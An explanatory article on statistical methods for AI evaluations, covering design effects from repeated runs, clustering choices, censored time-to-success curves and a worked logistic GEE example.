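# Generalised estimating equations and censored time-to-success curves in AI evaluations

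## Why repeated runs and unfinished attempts need their own statistics

An AI evaluation tests a model on a benchmark, which is a collection of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the results. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and many evaluators now run every task several times. Evaluators also limit each attempt, so an agent, meaning a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a browser or a command line, may still be working when its budget runs out. The textbook standard error requires independent observations, and an ordinary average requires complete ones. Evaluation data with repeated runs and unfinished attempts often meet neither condition.

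Statisticians developed methods for such data decades ago, largely for medical studies. In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier showed how to estimate the time until an event, such as death, when some patients leave the study before it happens. David Cox's 1972 regression model compares that timing between groups. In 1986, Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced generalised estimating equations (GEE), which fit a regression to outcomes that are correlated within groups, such as repeated measurements on the same person. In AI evaluations, the event is usually success, and the repeated measurements are runs.

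### The data table

One table can hold the data for both kinds of analysis. In the invented rows below, an item is one question or task, and a run is one fresh execution of the model on that item. Some evaluations allow several attempts within a run, with or without memory of earlier attempts. The condition is whatever the evaluator wants to compare, here two models.

| Item | Condition | Run | Attempt | Outcome | Reason for stopping |
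|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | model A | 1 | 1 | fail | |
| 17 | model A | 1 | 2 | pass | solved |
| 17 | model A | 2 | 1 | fail | |
| 17 | model A | 2 | 2 | fail | |
| 17 | model A | 2 | 3 | fail | attempt limit |
| 17 | model B | 1 | 1 | pass | solved |
| 18 | model A | 1 | 1 | fail | agent gave up |

Evaluators use such a table to estimate how often a model succeeds and how soon. One row per run is enough to estimate how often. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses a table of this shape, covering 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. The data come from METR, a research non-profit that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Each row gives the AI, the task, the run number, success or failure, and the time a human professional needs for the task. The table doesn't record how long the AI took, so evaluators can't use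 it to estimate how soon the AI succeeds.

Evaluators most easily lose the information in the last column. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can end a run in many ways. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes caps on messages and tokens, and UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* adds caps on turns, dollars and clock time. Inspect scores a run that reaches the message cap as it stands, presumably as incorrect. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, cut off each query after 120 seconds and likewise recorded timeouts as wrong answers. This is a fair way to measure how often runs succeed within two minutes, but it treats a run that needed 130 seconds the same as one that would never have succeeded.

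### Why runs of one item are correlated

Suppose a model runs 10 times on each of 100 items, and half of the 1,000 runs pass. The textbook standard error of the success rate, √(p(1 − p)/N) with p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, is 0.016. This is too small, because the formula would be right if every run used a new item, but here a model that has solved an item once will probably solve it again.

The ten runs of one item form a cluster, a group of observations that may be correlated with each other but that the analyst treats as independent of other groups. The intraclass correlation, r, is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster.

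Repeated runs of an item are correlated when items of different difficulty are pooled, even though each run starts afresh with new random numbers. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) states the usual assumption that, given the item, the runs are independent and share one success probability. But if we don't know how hard an item is, we learn something about its difficulty from the first run, and can then predict the second better than by guessing the overall average. If p_i is the model's chance of success on item i, and p is the average of p_i across items, the covariance between two runs of an item equals the variance of p_i across items. Dividing that by p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass/fail outcome, gives the correlation r. If all items were equally hard for the model, r would be 0. If the model always solved some items and never solved the rest, r would be 1, and runs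 after the first would add no information.

### The design effect

Take n items with m runs each. The variance of the sum of one item's m outcomes has m variance terms, each equal to p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to r × p(1 − p). Dividing by m² gives the variance of that item's average:

p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The items are independent of one another, so averaging over n of them divides the variance by n:

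p(1 − p)/(nm) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for nm independent runs. The other factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

With r = 0.6, ten runs per item give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 1,000 runs then carry as much information as about 156 independent runs (1,000/6.4), so the standard error is 0.040 rather than 0.016. The 95% interval is 42% to 58%, whereas the naive formula gives 47% to 53%.

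Spreading the same 1,000 runs over more items helps a good deal:

| Items | Runs per item | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 | 156 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.4 | 294 | 0.029 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.6 | 625 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.016 |

Repeating runs on the same 100 items reduces the standard error only from 0.050 with one run per item to 0.040 with ten. No number of additional runs would bring it below 0.039.

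Mustahsan and colleagues derive the correct variance and conclude from it that adding items is better than adding runs. But the standard error they recommend for confidence intervals divides by the total number of runs, which wrongly treats them all as independent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Running each item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added items first and then variants of the prompt.

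The table above assumes that new items are free, but they often cost money because somebody has to write and check them. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the best number of runs per item when items cost money too. In the notation used here, it is √((1 − r)/r × cost of an item/cost of a run). At r = 0.6, with an item that costs as much as 100 runs, this is about eight. Apart from any gain in precision, repeated runs are needed to estimate r.

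Qiu tested the formula on real evaluations with a different sort of cluster, mathematics problems that share a template. The standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Using r from a separate pilot, the plain design effect predicted a 2.77-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the increase measured on held-out problems was 3.52-fold. Most of the shortfall arose because the pool was small, and drawing many templates from it without replacement made the baseline unusually precise. A version of the formula that allowed for this predicted a 3.49-fold increase.

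The design effect treats the items as a sample from a larger population of tasks. If only these 100 items matter, differences in their difficulty add no error, and the standard error in the example falls to 0.010, below the naive figure. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval from pooled runs in their data was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

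### How strongly real runs agree

The value r = 0.6 is realistic, and low for some evaluations. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. If the runs were independent and each had a 90% chance of success, all five would agree only 59% of the time. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744. When the intervals accounted for this correlation, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes output less random, and a higher temperature might well weaken the agreement between runs.

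METR's data have the same feature. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of run sets (all the runs of one AI on one task) were unanimous. This figure is not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 79.7%, because unanimity becomes rarer as the number of runs in a set grows. They compared the 83% with the roughly 60% predicted by a model in which all runs are independent and success depends only on the AI and the task's human time. The gap is not a value of r, but it shows that tasks of equal length for humans differ a lot in how hard they are for a given AI. METR takes these differences into account in its published intervals by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks, then runs, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

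Repeated runs are less correlated for agents with web search. Mustahsan and colleagues mostly used 64 runs per question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, where the agent must combine several documents. Even a low correlation matters with so many runs. At r = 0.30, the design effect for 64 runs is about 20, so they provide about as much information as three independent runs. The same problem affects models used as judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and treating the ratings as independent understated the standard error by a median factor of 2.7.

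### A published result that did not hold up

This correlation has already invalidated a published finding in medicine. *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues, JAMA, 2024) reported a study in which GPT-3.5 had to accept or reject 30 medical abstracts, each shown under 30 university affiliations in three tiers of prestige. The study repeated each of the 900 combinations 250 times, for a total of 225,000 answers. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier affiliation, 37.5% with a mid-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one.

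Analysts usually compare such rates using odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.8, for example, means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they equal 0 when the probability is one half. Regressions for pass/fail outcomes use log-odds because they have no upper or lower limit, so no effect can push a probability below 0 or above 1. With all answers treated as independent, the odds of acceptance were 1.04 times as high for the top tier as for the middle one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.06, p < 0.001).

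*Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, a conference poster by Gallo, Goh and colleagues, uses a JAMA paper to show how ignoring correlation misleads. The figures are in *Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024). When its regression allowed each abstract and each affiliation its own level of acceptance, the odds ratio became 1.07 (interval 0.95 to 1.22, p = 0.27). The gap between the middle and low tiers, previously significant at p = 0.002, was no longer significant (p = 0.36).

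Gallo and colleagues put the intraclass correlation at 0.69, at which 250 repeats carry as much information as 1.45 independent answers. This probably overstates the information lost, because the 0.69 comes from a logistic model. As Mandujano Reyes (2026) points out in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a share of variance on the log-odds scale is larger than the correlation between the 0/1 outcomes. The new p-values do not depend on the 0.69. They depend more on the number of universities, because every abstract appeared under every tier, so differences between abstracts largely cancel, but each tier had only ten universities, and more prompting does not increase that number. The reanalysis also does not rule out bias in GPT-3.5, since the interval still includes odds 22% higher in the top tier.

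### Unfinished runs

Unfinished runs make it hard to estimate how soon a model succeeds. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 30 steps. Six succeed, at steps 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 25, and four reach the limit unsolved. The average over the six successes is 12.3 steps, which makes the model look faster than it is because it leaves out the slow runs. Entering 30 for the other four gives 19.4, which is still too low, since each of them would have needed more than 30 steps if it succeeded at all.

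These four runs are right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the event, so the evaluator knows only that the event time is later than the last observed step. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines the recorded time as the smaller of the time the agent needs and the time at which observation stops. It gives the usual reason for stopping early, that interactions are expensive.

A survival curve uses the information in censored runs. It gives the share of runs in which the event has not yet happened, so here it starts at 1, falls to 0.6 at step 12, and stays at 0.4 from step 25 to the limit. One minus this curve is the cumulative success curve, which reaches one half at step 18. We can read that off without guessing what the unfinished runs would have done. The hazard is the chance of the event at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. Just before step 12, seven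 runs were still going, and one succeeded at that step, so the estimated hazard there is 1/7. When runs stop at different points, the Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival curve from these step-by-step chances.

The event being timed can also be a failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps until they make a "claim", which ends their participation and counts as a failure in the analysis. Agents that never claim are right-censored at step 20, and a regression on the log-odds of the hazard compares the experimental conditions.

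All this works only if the fact that a run was stopped gives no information about its chance of later success. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore treats a run as censored if it reached a step budget shared by every run of the benchmark, but does not treat it as censored if it ended because the software could not parse the model's output. Giving up, as the agent did on item 18 in the table above, is a third case, and an analyst needs the table's last column to distinguish it from running out of steps.

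## Deciding what to estimate and what counts as a cluster

With ten runs on each of 100 items, the standard error was 0.040 when the items stood for a larger population of tasks, and 0.010 when only those 100 items mattered. The data are the same in both cases, so software can't determine which figure the evaluator needs. The evaluator has to decide what quantity to estimate, called the estimand, before choosing a method, and the right clusters depend largely on that decision.

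### These items, or all items like them

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its success rate on all potential items similar to those.

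The average over items estimates both, but with different errors. Let w be the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single run on item i, and let s² be the variance of p_i across items. With n items and m runs of each, the variance of the average is:

- w/(nm) for benchmark accuracy
- s²/n + w/(nm) for generalised accuracy

In the example, r = 0.6 splits the variance of a single outcome, 0.25, into s² = 0.15 and w = 0.10, which gives the two standard errors above. More runs per problem shrink w/(nm) towards zero but do not change s²/n. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, for their programming problems, unlimited runs per problem would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most, compared with a single run.

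Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Every repeat of the evaluation gives exactly 50%, so the estimate of benchmark accuracy has no sampling error. The estimate of generalised accuracy still has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 such problems.

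The choice between estimating benchmark accuracy and accuracy on new items can also change the result of a comparison between models. Suppose two models each have a standard error of 0.010 from run-to-run noise on the 100 items, and model B scores 4 percentage points more than model A. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √(0.010² + 0.010²) = 0.014, so B's lead is clear. But if B's advantage varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.30, because the models are good at different things, the standard error for new items is √(0.30²/100 + 0.014²) = 0.033, and the lead could easily be due to chance. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, raises the same possibility for pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

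Ye recommends the fixed-benchmark target for reporting a score on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed bank of items, or comparing two models on the same problems. The wider target is right when the problems represent a population of tasks. Comparisons between models arguably call for the wider target more often than Ye's list suggests, because readers usually want to know which model will do better on their own tasks.

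The wider claim also needs a stronger assumption. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the items must come from the distribution to which the evaluator wants to generalise, and they must be independent of the model, so the model can't have trained on them. Few benchmarks strictly meet this assumption. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, rather than a random sample from a defined population, and they call the wider reading an idealisation. An interval for generalised accuracy accounts for chance in the draw of items, but not for systematic differences between the benchmark and the work people want done.

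A GEE normally calculates its standard errors from the variation between clusters. If the items are the clusters, this variation includes differences in item difficulty, so the standard errors suit generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs the variation between runs of the same item instead, which requires at least two runs per item.

### These models, or models in general

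The same choice arises for models. "Model A beats model B" is a claim about two named models, whereas "Language models favour prestigious universities" is about models as a class, so the tested models are a sample of that class.

Data from one model can't support a claim about models as a class. Clustering by model would leave a single cluster, so there would be no way to estimate how much models vary. Software may not warn about this. A GEE chooses its estimates so that certain weighted sums of the residuals, added over all clusters, equal zero. If there is only one cluster, that cluster's sums are zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. The evaluator must therefore treat the model as fixed and the items as the sample.

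Running the model more often doesn't help. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that fresh replies from one model may be independent draws from that model's outputs, but they are not independent in the way that replies from different people are. For studies with very few models, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, similarly advises researchers to present differences between the models as descriptions of those models only, and to generalise over items drawn from a defined population of questions.

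*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies a stricter rule that ranking models requires treating each model as a cluster. It says that with 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5% test then gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. This rule is too strict for a ranking of named models, because they are not a random sample from a larger set and the ranking is only about them. Mandujano Reyes treats the models as fixed and the questions as random for this kind of comparison. The stricter rule does apply to general claims such as "larger models are more consistent", where the number of models limits the evidence however many items each one answers.

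*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated its six models as fixed in the main analysis and, in a check, as a sample from a wider population, each with its own baseline error rate. In the check, the odds of one type of error were 0.17 times as high under one conversation-memory setting as under the other (95% interval 0.12 to 0.23). The paper warns that six models give a very imprecise estimate of how much models vary. The check also assumed that the memory setting changed the odds by the same factor in every model, so the narrow interval is weak evidence about a seventh model.

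These choices determine what the evaluator treats as a sample:

| Claim | Fixed | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solves 50% of this benchmark | model and items | runs |
| Model A beats model B on tasks like these | models | items |
| Models in general struggle with these 20 puzzles | items | models |
| This prompt helps models in general on tasks like these | neither | items and models |

### Nested clusters

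Items are not always independent, so the evaluator may need clusters larger than a single item. *GYROval* cites a rule from the econometrician Alberto Abadie and colleagues that the right clusters depend on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the conditions, not on correlation alone.

Suppose the writers of a reading test chose 10 passages and wrote 10 questions about each. They sampled passages, so the passages are the clusters. If a model answers each question five times, the runs are nested within questions and the questions within passages. Clustering by passage accounts for both levels, because a GEE requires independence only between clusters and allows any correlation within them. The data therefore form 10 clusters of 50 outcomes rather than 100 clusters of five. With only 10 clusters, the analysis needs special corrections.

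Assignment also affects what counts as a cluster. In the JAMA study of affiliation bias, each university belonged to one prestige tier, so the university is the cluster for comparing tiers.

The outermost level of clustering can be hard to identify. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. Its 250 templates derive from 100 original questions, each of which appears at two or three difficulty levels. Qiu first split the templates into pilot and held-out sets separately within each difficulty level, then found that 28 to 37 of the original questions were in both sets. Clustering by template makes the same mistake, because it treats versions of one question as independent.

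The importance of the outer level varies a lot. Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 between variants of one template. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance for the median system. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

A grouping can explain a lot of variance without being a cluster. Qiu sorted MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into 35 cells by subject and difficulty level. The correlation within cells was 0.40. When each sample was made up of whole cells, the design effect predicted a 3.14-fold increase in the spread of scores, fairly close to the measured 2.87. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, the increase disappeared, and ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.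 If any new version of a benchmark would have the same subjects in the same proportions, subject is a fixed part of the design, so the evaluator can include it in the regression as a predictor and need not cluster by it.

### Crossed designs

When every model answers every item, items and models are crossed, with neither nested within the other. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used this design to audit Llama, Gemma and Ministral. Each model replied to the same 376,350 posts from 57 Reddit forums, producing about 1.1 million replies in total. The same Llama model then judged most features of the replies' style, such as whether a reply took the perspective of an insider in the community concerned. A larger Llama model judged whether replies generalised about groups of people. For each feature, the researchers fitted a separate GEE for each combination of country and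 topic, with the post as the cluster, so each cluster contained three replies, one from each model.

This design treats the three models as fixed and the posts as the sample, so the results describe these models on similar posts. For example, Ministral took the insider's perspective about 11 percentage points more often than the other two models. It also treats different posts as independent. Pawar and colleagues did not use Reddit users' identities, so several posts by one person would count as separate clusters.

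Keeping all replies to a post in one cluster usually makes comparisons between models more precise. The variance of the difference between two models' averages is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If posts that get an insider's reply from one model tend to get one from the others, the covariance is positive, which reduces the variance of the difference. Ignoring shared items therefore usually makes the interval for a difference between models too wide, while ignoring repeated runs makes the interval for a single model too narrow.

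Mandujano Reyes shows the size of this effect for six models that answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. A regression that allowed for differences between subjects, but not between questions, gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Allowing for differences between questions as well reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from comparing the models question by question.

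If both crossed factors are samples, clustering by one of them is not enough. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes such a case, in which up to 2,700 biographical profiles were each paired with up to 116 survey questions. Two answers may be correlated because they share a question or because they share a profile. Two-way clustering, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, developed for linear and logistic regressions among others, allows for both:

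variance = variance clustered by question + variance clustered by profile − variance clustered by question and profile together

The third term is subtracted because the first two both count pairs of answers that share a question and a profile. If the three standard errors were 0.040, 0.020 and 0.010, the two-way standard error would be √(0.0016 + 0.0004 − 0.0001) = 0.044. Two-way clustering never changes the estimated effects, but it can change which are significant. In *Framing the Narrative*, the large effects of ideology remained significant, while several small effects of race and age did not.

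Two-way clustering needs a fair number of groups on both sides. It can't turn three models into evidence about models in general.

### Dependence that item clusters miss

Clustering by item can't account for influences that link outcomes across items, such as a shared judge. In the audit by Pawar and colleagues, Llama scored its own replies and those of the other two models. If it misclassifies a common phrase, the error recurs across thousands of posts and shifts all clusters together, so the standard errors don't reflect it. The researchers therefore claim significance only under a fixed measuring instrument. When they tried Gemma as the judge on a test set, its agreement with Llama was 0.73. For one feature, whether a reply was relevant, one of the two human annotators accepted only 51% of the judge's labels.

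Using the same judge to score two outcomes can also create a correlation between them. Pawar and colleagues found that replies from an insider's perspective were more likely to sound empathetic. But a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" counts towards both features because it is in the first person, so part of the association may come from the judging, and adding more posts would not correct that. They suggest scoring the replies again with a judge from another model family.

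Items are also linked if an agent keeps notes from one to the next, because its result on item 30 may depend on the previous 29. The whole sequence is then one cluster, even if it contains 100 items. To measure the uncertainty, the evaluator needs several sequences that each start with an empty memory, preferably with the items in different orders. Lin makes the same point about conversations, where 40 prompts in one session yield 40 observations from a single cluster.

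Runs that start around the same time can also be dependent, because a model update or a broken tool can affect all of them. Lin warns that some custom software caches replies, returning a stored reply when a prompt is repeated, which makes runs of the same item agree artificially. Clustering by item still gives a valid standard error for generalised accuracy, although the repeated runs add no information. The formula for benchmark accuracy fails because it assumes that runs of the same item are independent. Zhou and colleagues list caching and changes in the service over time as threats to their analysis, and they did not monitor either.

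Zhao looked for such dependence in METR's data by grouping runs into batches, starting a new batch whenever more than an hour passed between one run's start and the next. For tasks with both same-batch and different-batch pairs of runs, Zhao compared how often both runs succeeded in each kind of pair. The difference, divided by the average variance of a run around its task's success rate, is the excess correlation from sharing a batch, which should be zero if batches don't matter.

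| Data release | Models | Excess correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | all | 0.008 | −0.111 to 0.120 |
| TH1.0 | frontier | 0.166 | −0.427 to 0.819 |
| TH1.1 | all | −0.037 | −0.182 to 0.087 |
| TH1.1 | frontier | −0.114 | −0.349 to 0.074 |

Frontier models here are those that succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human at least 100 minutes. None of the estimates differs significantly from zero, but the check has little power. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5% to 13% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. Yet with ten runs of each item in one batch, a correlation of 0.1 would multiply the variance for benchmark accuracy by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The results for all models together are evidence against a strong batch effect but don't rule out a modest one, and the results for the frontier models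 in TH1.0 rule out very little. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so their results aren't independent.

Evaluators can reduce the risk from batch effects when they schedule the runs. In separate experiments on reasoning models, Zhao shuffled all of an experiment's requests and submitted them together, so that no condition had a batch to itself. Spreading each item's runs over several days would also let evaluators check for batch effects later.

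### How much weight each cluster gets

Clusters often differ in size, and the evaluator has to decide whether large ones should count for more. Suppose a model solves 70% of 90 tasks from one repository and 30% of 10 tasks from another. Its success rate is 66% averaged over tasks and 50% averaged over repositories. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model will do on an unfamiliar repository may prefer the average over repositories. The published SWE-bench score is an average over tasks. In Qiu's data, drawing repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points from the score for all 500 tasks, mostly because it changed the mix of task difficulty.

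Zhao weights each task in METR's task families by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, which is a compromise between counting 16 times as much and counting the same.

Weighting matters most when the outcome determines the size of the cluster. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 items at the first attempt and never solves the other 50. Each run stops at success or after six attempts. The solvable items use 50 attempts, all successful, and the others use 300, all failures. So 50 of 350 attempts (14%) succeed, although the model solves 50% of the items.

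| Attempt limit | Total attempts | Attempts that succeed | Items solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 350 | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 1,050 | 5% | 50% |

The 14% is useful for budgeting because the evaluator pays for seven attempts per solved item. It is a poor measure of the model's ability because it depends on the attempt limit. A regression with one equally weighted row per attempt would estimate the 14%. Clustering by item would correct the standard error but not change the estimate.

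Weighting each attempt by one over the number of attempts on its item gives the right answer of 50% here, but it doesn't work in general. If every attempt on every item instead has a one-in-two chance of success, about half of all attempts succeed, so the unweighted average is correct. With weights, a run solved at attempt k contributes 1/k, and the average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + …, or about 0.69 with a limit of six attempts. That is neither the chance per attempt (0.50) nor the share of items solved within six attempts (0.98).

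An outcome is safer if its meaning doesn't depend on when runs stop. To estimate how often the model succeeds, the evaluator can use one row per run and record whether the model solved the item within six attempts. To estimate how soon it succeeds, the evaluator can keep one row per attempt and estimate the chance of success at each attempt among runs still going.

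## Fitting a logistic GEE step by step

Once the evaluator has chosen the estimand and the clusters, they can fit a logistic GEE, which models the log-odds of success, to a table with one row per run and a pass/fail outcome. The original method, from *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* (Liang and Zeger, 1986), requires a correct model only for the average outcome. It allows for correlation within clusters without requiring a correct model of it.

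### The mean model

Let y_ij be 1 if run j of item i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let μ_ij be the expected success rate for that run. With two conditions, the mean model is:

log(μ_ij/(1 − μ_ij)) = β₀ + β₁x_ij

Here x_ij is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, and the function that turns a probability into log-odds is called the logit link. β₀ is the log-odds for model A, β₁ is model B's log-odds minus model A's, and e^β₁ is the odds ratio. The formula has no term for the individual item, so μ_ij is a success rate averaged over items, not the chance of success on item i.

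The variance needs no model of its own, because for a pass/fail outcome it is always μ(1 − μ).

Adding predictors changes what each coefficient means. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied AI judges, models that read a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions and rate the actions safe or unsafe. The outcome in its GEE is whether a judge's verdict flipped between two readings of the same record. The predictors are whether the researchers rewrote the policy between the readings, whether the case was ambiguous, and the product of the two. Because the model includes the product, the coefficient for rewriting is the effect in clear cases only. The effect in ambiguous cases is that coefficient plus the coefficient of the product. The record is the cluster because all comparisons for one record share the readings under the original policy and are therefore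 correlated.

### The estimating equation

The GEE chooses the coefficients that solve this equation:

Σ_i D_i′ V_i⁻¹ (y_i − μ_i) = 0

The sum runs over items, and each item contributes three parts:

- **y_i − μ_i** is the list of residuals for item i, one for each run.
- **V_i** is the assumed covariance matrix of the item's outcomes. It equals S_i R S_i, where S_i is a diagonal matrix of the standard deviations √(μ_ij(1 − μ_ij)) and R is the working correlation matrix.
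- **D_i** holds the derivatives of the expected success rates with respect to the coefficients. With the logit link, the derivative for each coefficient is μ_ij(1 − μ_ij) times its predictor (for β₀, the predictor is 1).

Each coefficient has one equation, which sets a weighted sum of residuals to zero. If R is the identity matrix, meaning that we treat runs as independent, D_i and V_i largely cancel and each equation becomes Σ x_ij(y_ij − μ_ij) = 0. This is ordinary logistic regression, which makes the expected number of successes in each condition equal the actual number.

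A positive working correlation gives each run less weight when its item has more runs. If there is only one success rate to estimate and every pair of runs of the same item has the same correlation r, each run of an item with m runs gets a weight proportional to 1/(1 + (m − 1)r), which is the reciprocal of the design effect.

*Statistical Analysis of Correlated Data Using Generalized Estimating Equations* (Hanley, Negassa and colleagues, 2003) gives an example of two households in which 0 of 3 and 4 of 5 people have a positive outcome. The ordinary average is 4/8 = 0.50. The GEE estimate of the within-household correlation is r = 0.45, which gives each person a weight of 0.53 in the smaller household and 0.36 in the larger one. The weighted average is (4 × 0.36)/(3 × 0.53 + 5 × 0.36) = 0.42, close to the 0.40 that comes from averaging the two household rates.

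### The algorithm

The weights depend on the correlation, and estimating the correlation requires residuals, which depend on the coefficients. The software therefore alternates between the two:

1. Fit an ordinary logistic regression, which treats all runs as independent, to get starting values for the coefficients.
2. Divide each residual by its standard deviation: e_ij = (y_ij − μ_ij)/√(μ_ij(1 − μ_ij)).
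3. Estimate the working correlation. If all pairs of runs of an item have the same correlation (an exchangeable structure), the estimate is the average of e_ij × e_ik over all such pairs. Other structures use other averages.
4. Update the coefficients by adding H⁻¹ Σ_i D_i′ V_i⁻¹ (y_i − μ_i), where H = Σ_i D_i′ V_i⁻¹ D_i.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.
6. Compute the sandwich variance of the coefficients.

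For step 6, let u_i = D_i′ V_i⁻¹ (y_i − μ_i), the contribution of item i to the estimating equation. The contributions add up to zero, but individually they vary, and this variation measures the uncertainty:

sandwich variance = H⁻¹ (Σ_i u_i u_i′) H⁻¹

The sandwich variance is named for its formula, which puts the observed scatter between two copies of H⁻¹. If the working correlation is right and there are many items, the middle part is close to H, so the whole expression is close to H⁻¹. H⁻¹ is the model-based variance, which is valid only if the working correlation is right. With enough clusters, the sandwich variance is valid even when that correlation is wrong.

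Weng and colleagues write the sandwich formula with R where it should have V_i. Their version is correct only if every outcome has the same variance, but the variances of pass/fail outcomes generally differ when conditions have different success rates.

### Five items by hand

Suppose a model runs four times on each of five items and succeeds 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 times. It passes 10 of 20 runs, so ordinary logistic regression gives a success rate of 0.5 and β₀ = 0. The naive standard error of the success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/20) = 0.112.

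Each residual is +0.5 or −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives +1 or −1. Two runs with the same result have a product of +1, and two runs with different results have a product of −1. Each item has six pairs of runs:

| Item | Successes | Sum of residuals | Sum of products over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
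| 5 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 22 |

The estimated correlation is 22/30 = 0.73. Some software subtracts the number of coefficients from the counts of runs and pairs, which gives 0.72. All items have the same number of runs, so all runs keep the same weight. The update therefore leaves the success rate at 0.5, and the algorithm has converged.

The sandwich variance is easiest to calculate with an independence working correlation, which gives the same answer here. Each u_i is then the sum of item i's residuals, so the middle of the sandwich is 2² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 2² = 16. H is 20 × 0.25 = 5. The variance of β₀ is therefore 16/5² = 0.64, and the standard error of β₀ is 0.8 in log-odds. To convert a small change in log-odds to a change in probability, we multiply by μ(1 − μ) = 0.25, which gives a standard error of 0.20 for the success rate.

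Allowing for the correlation almost doubles the standard error. The 95% interval, calculated in log-odds and converted to probabilities, is 17% to 83%, compared with 29% to 71% if the runs are treated as independent.

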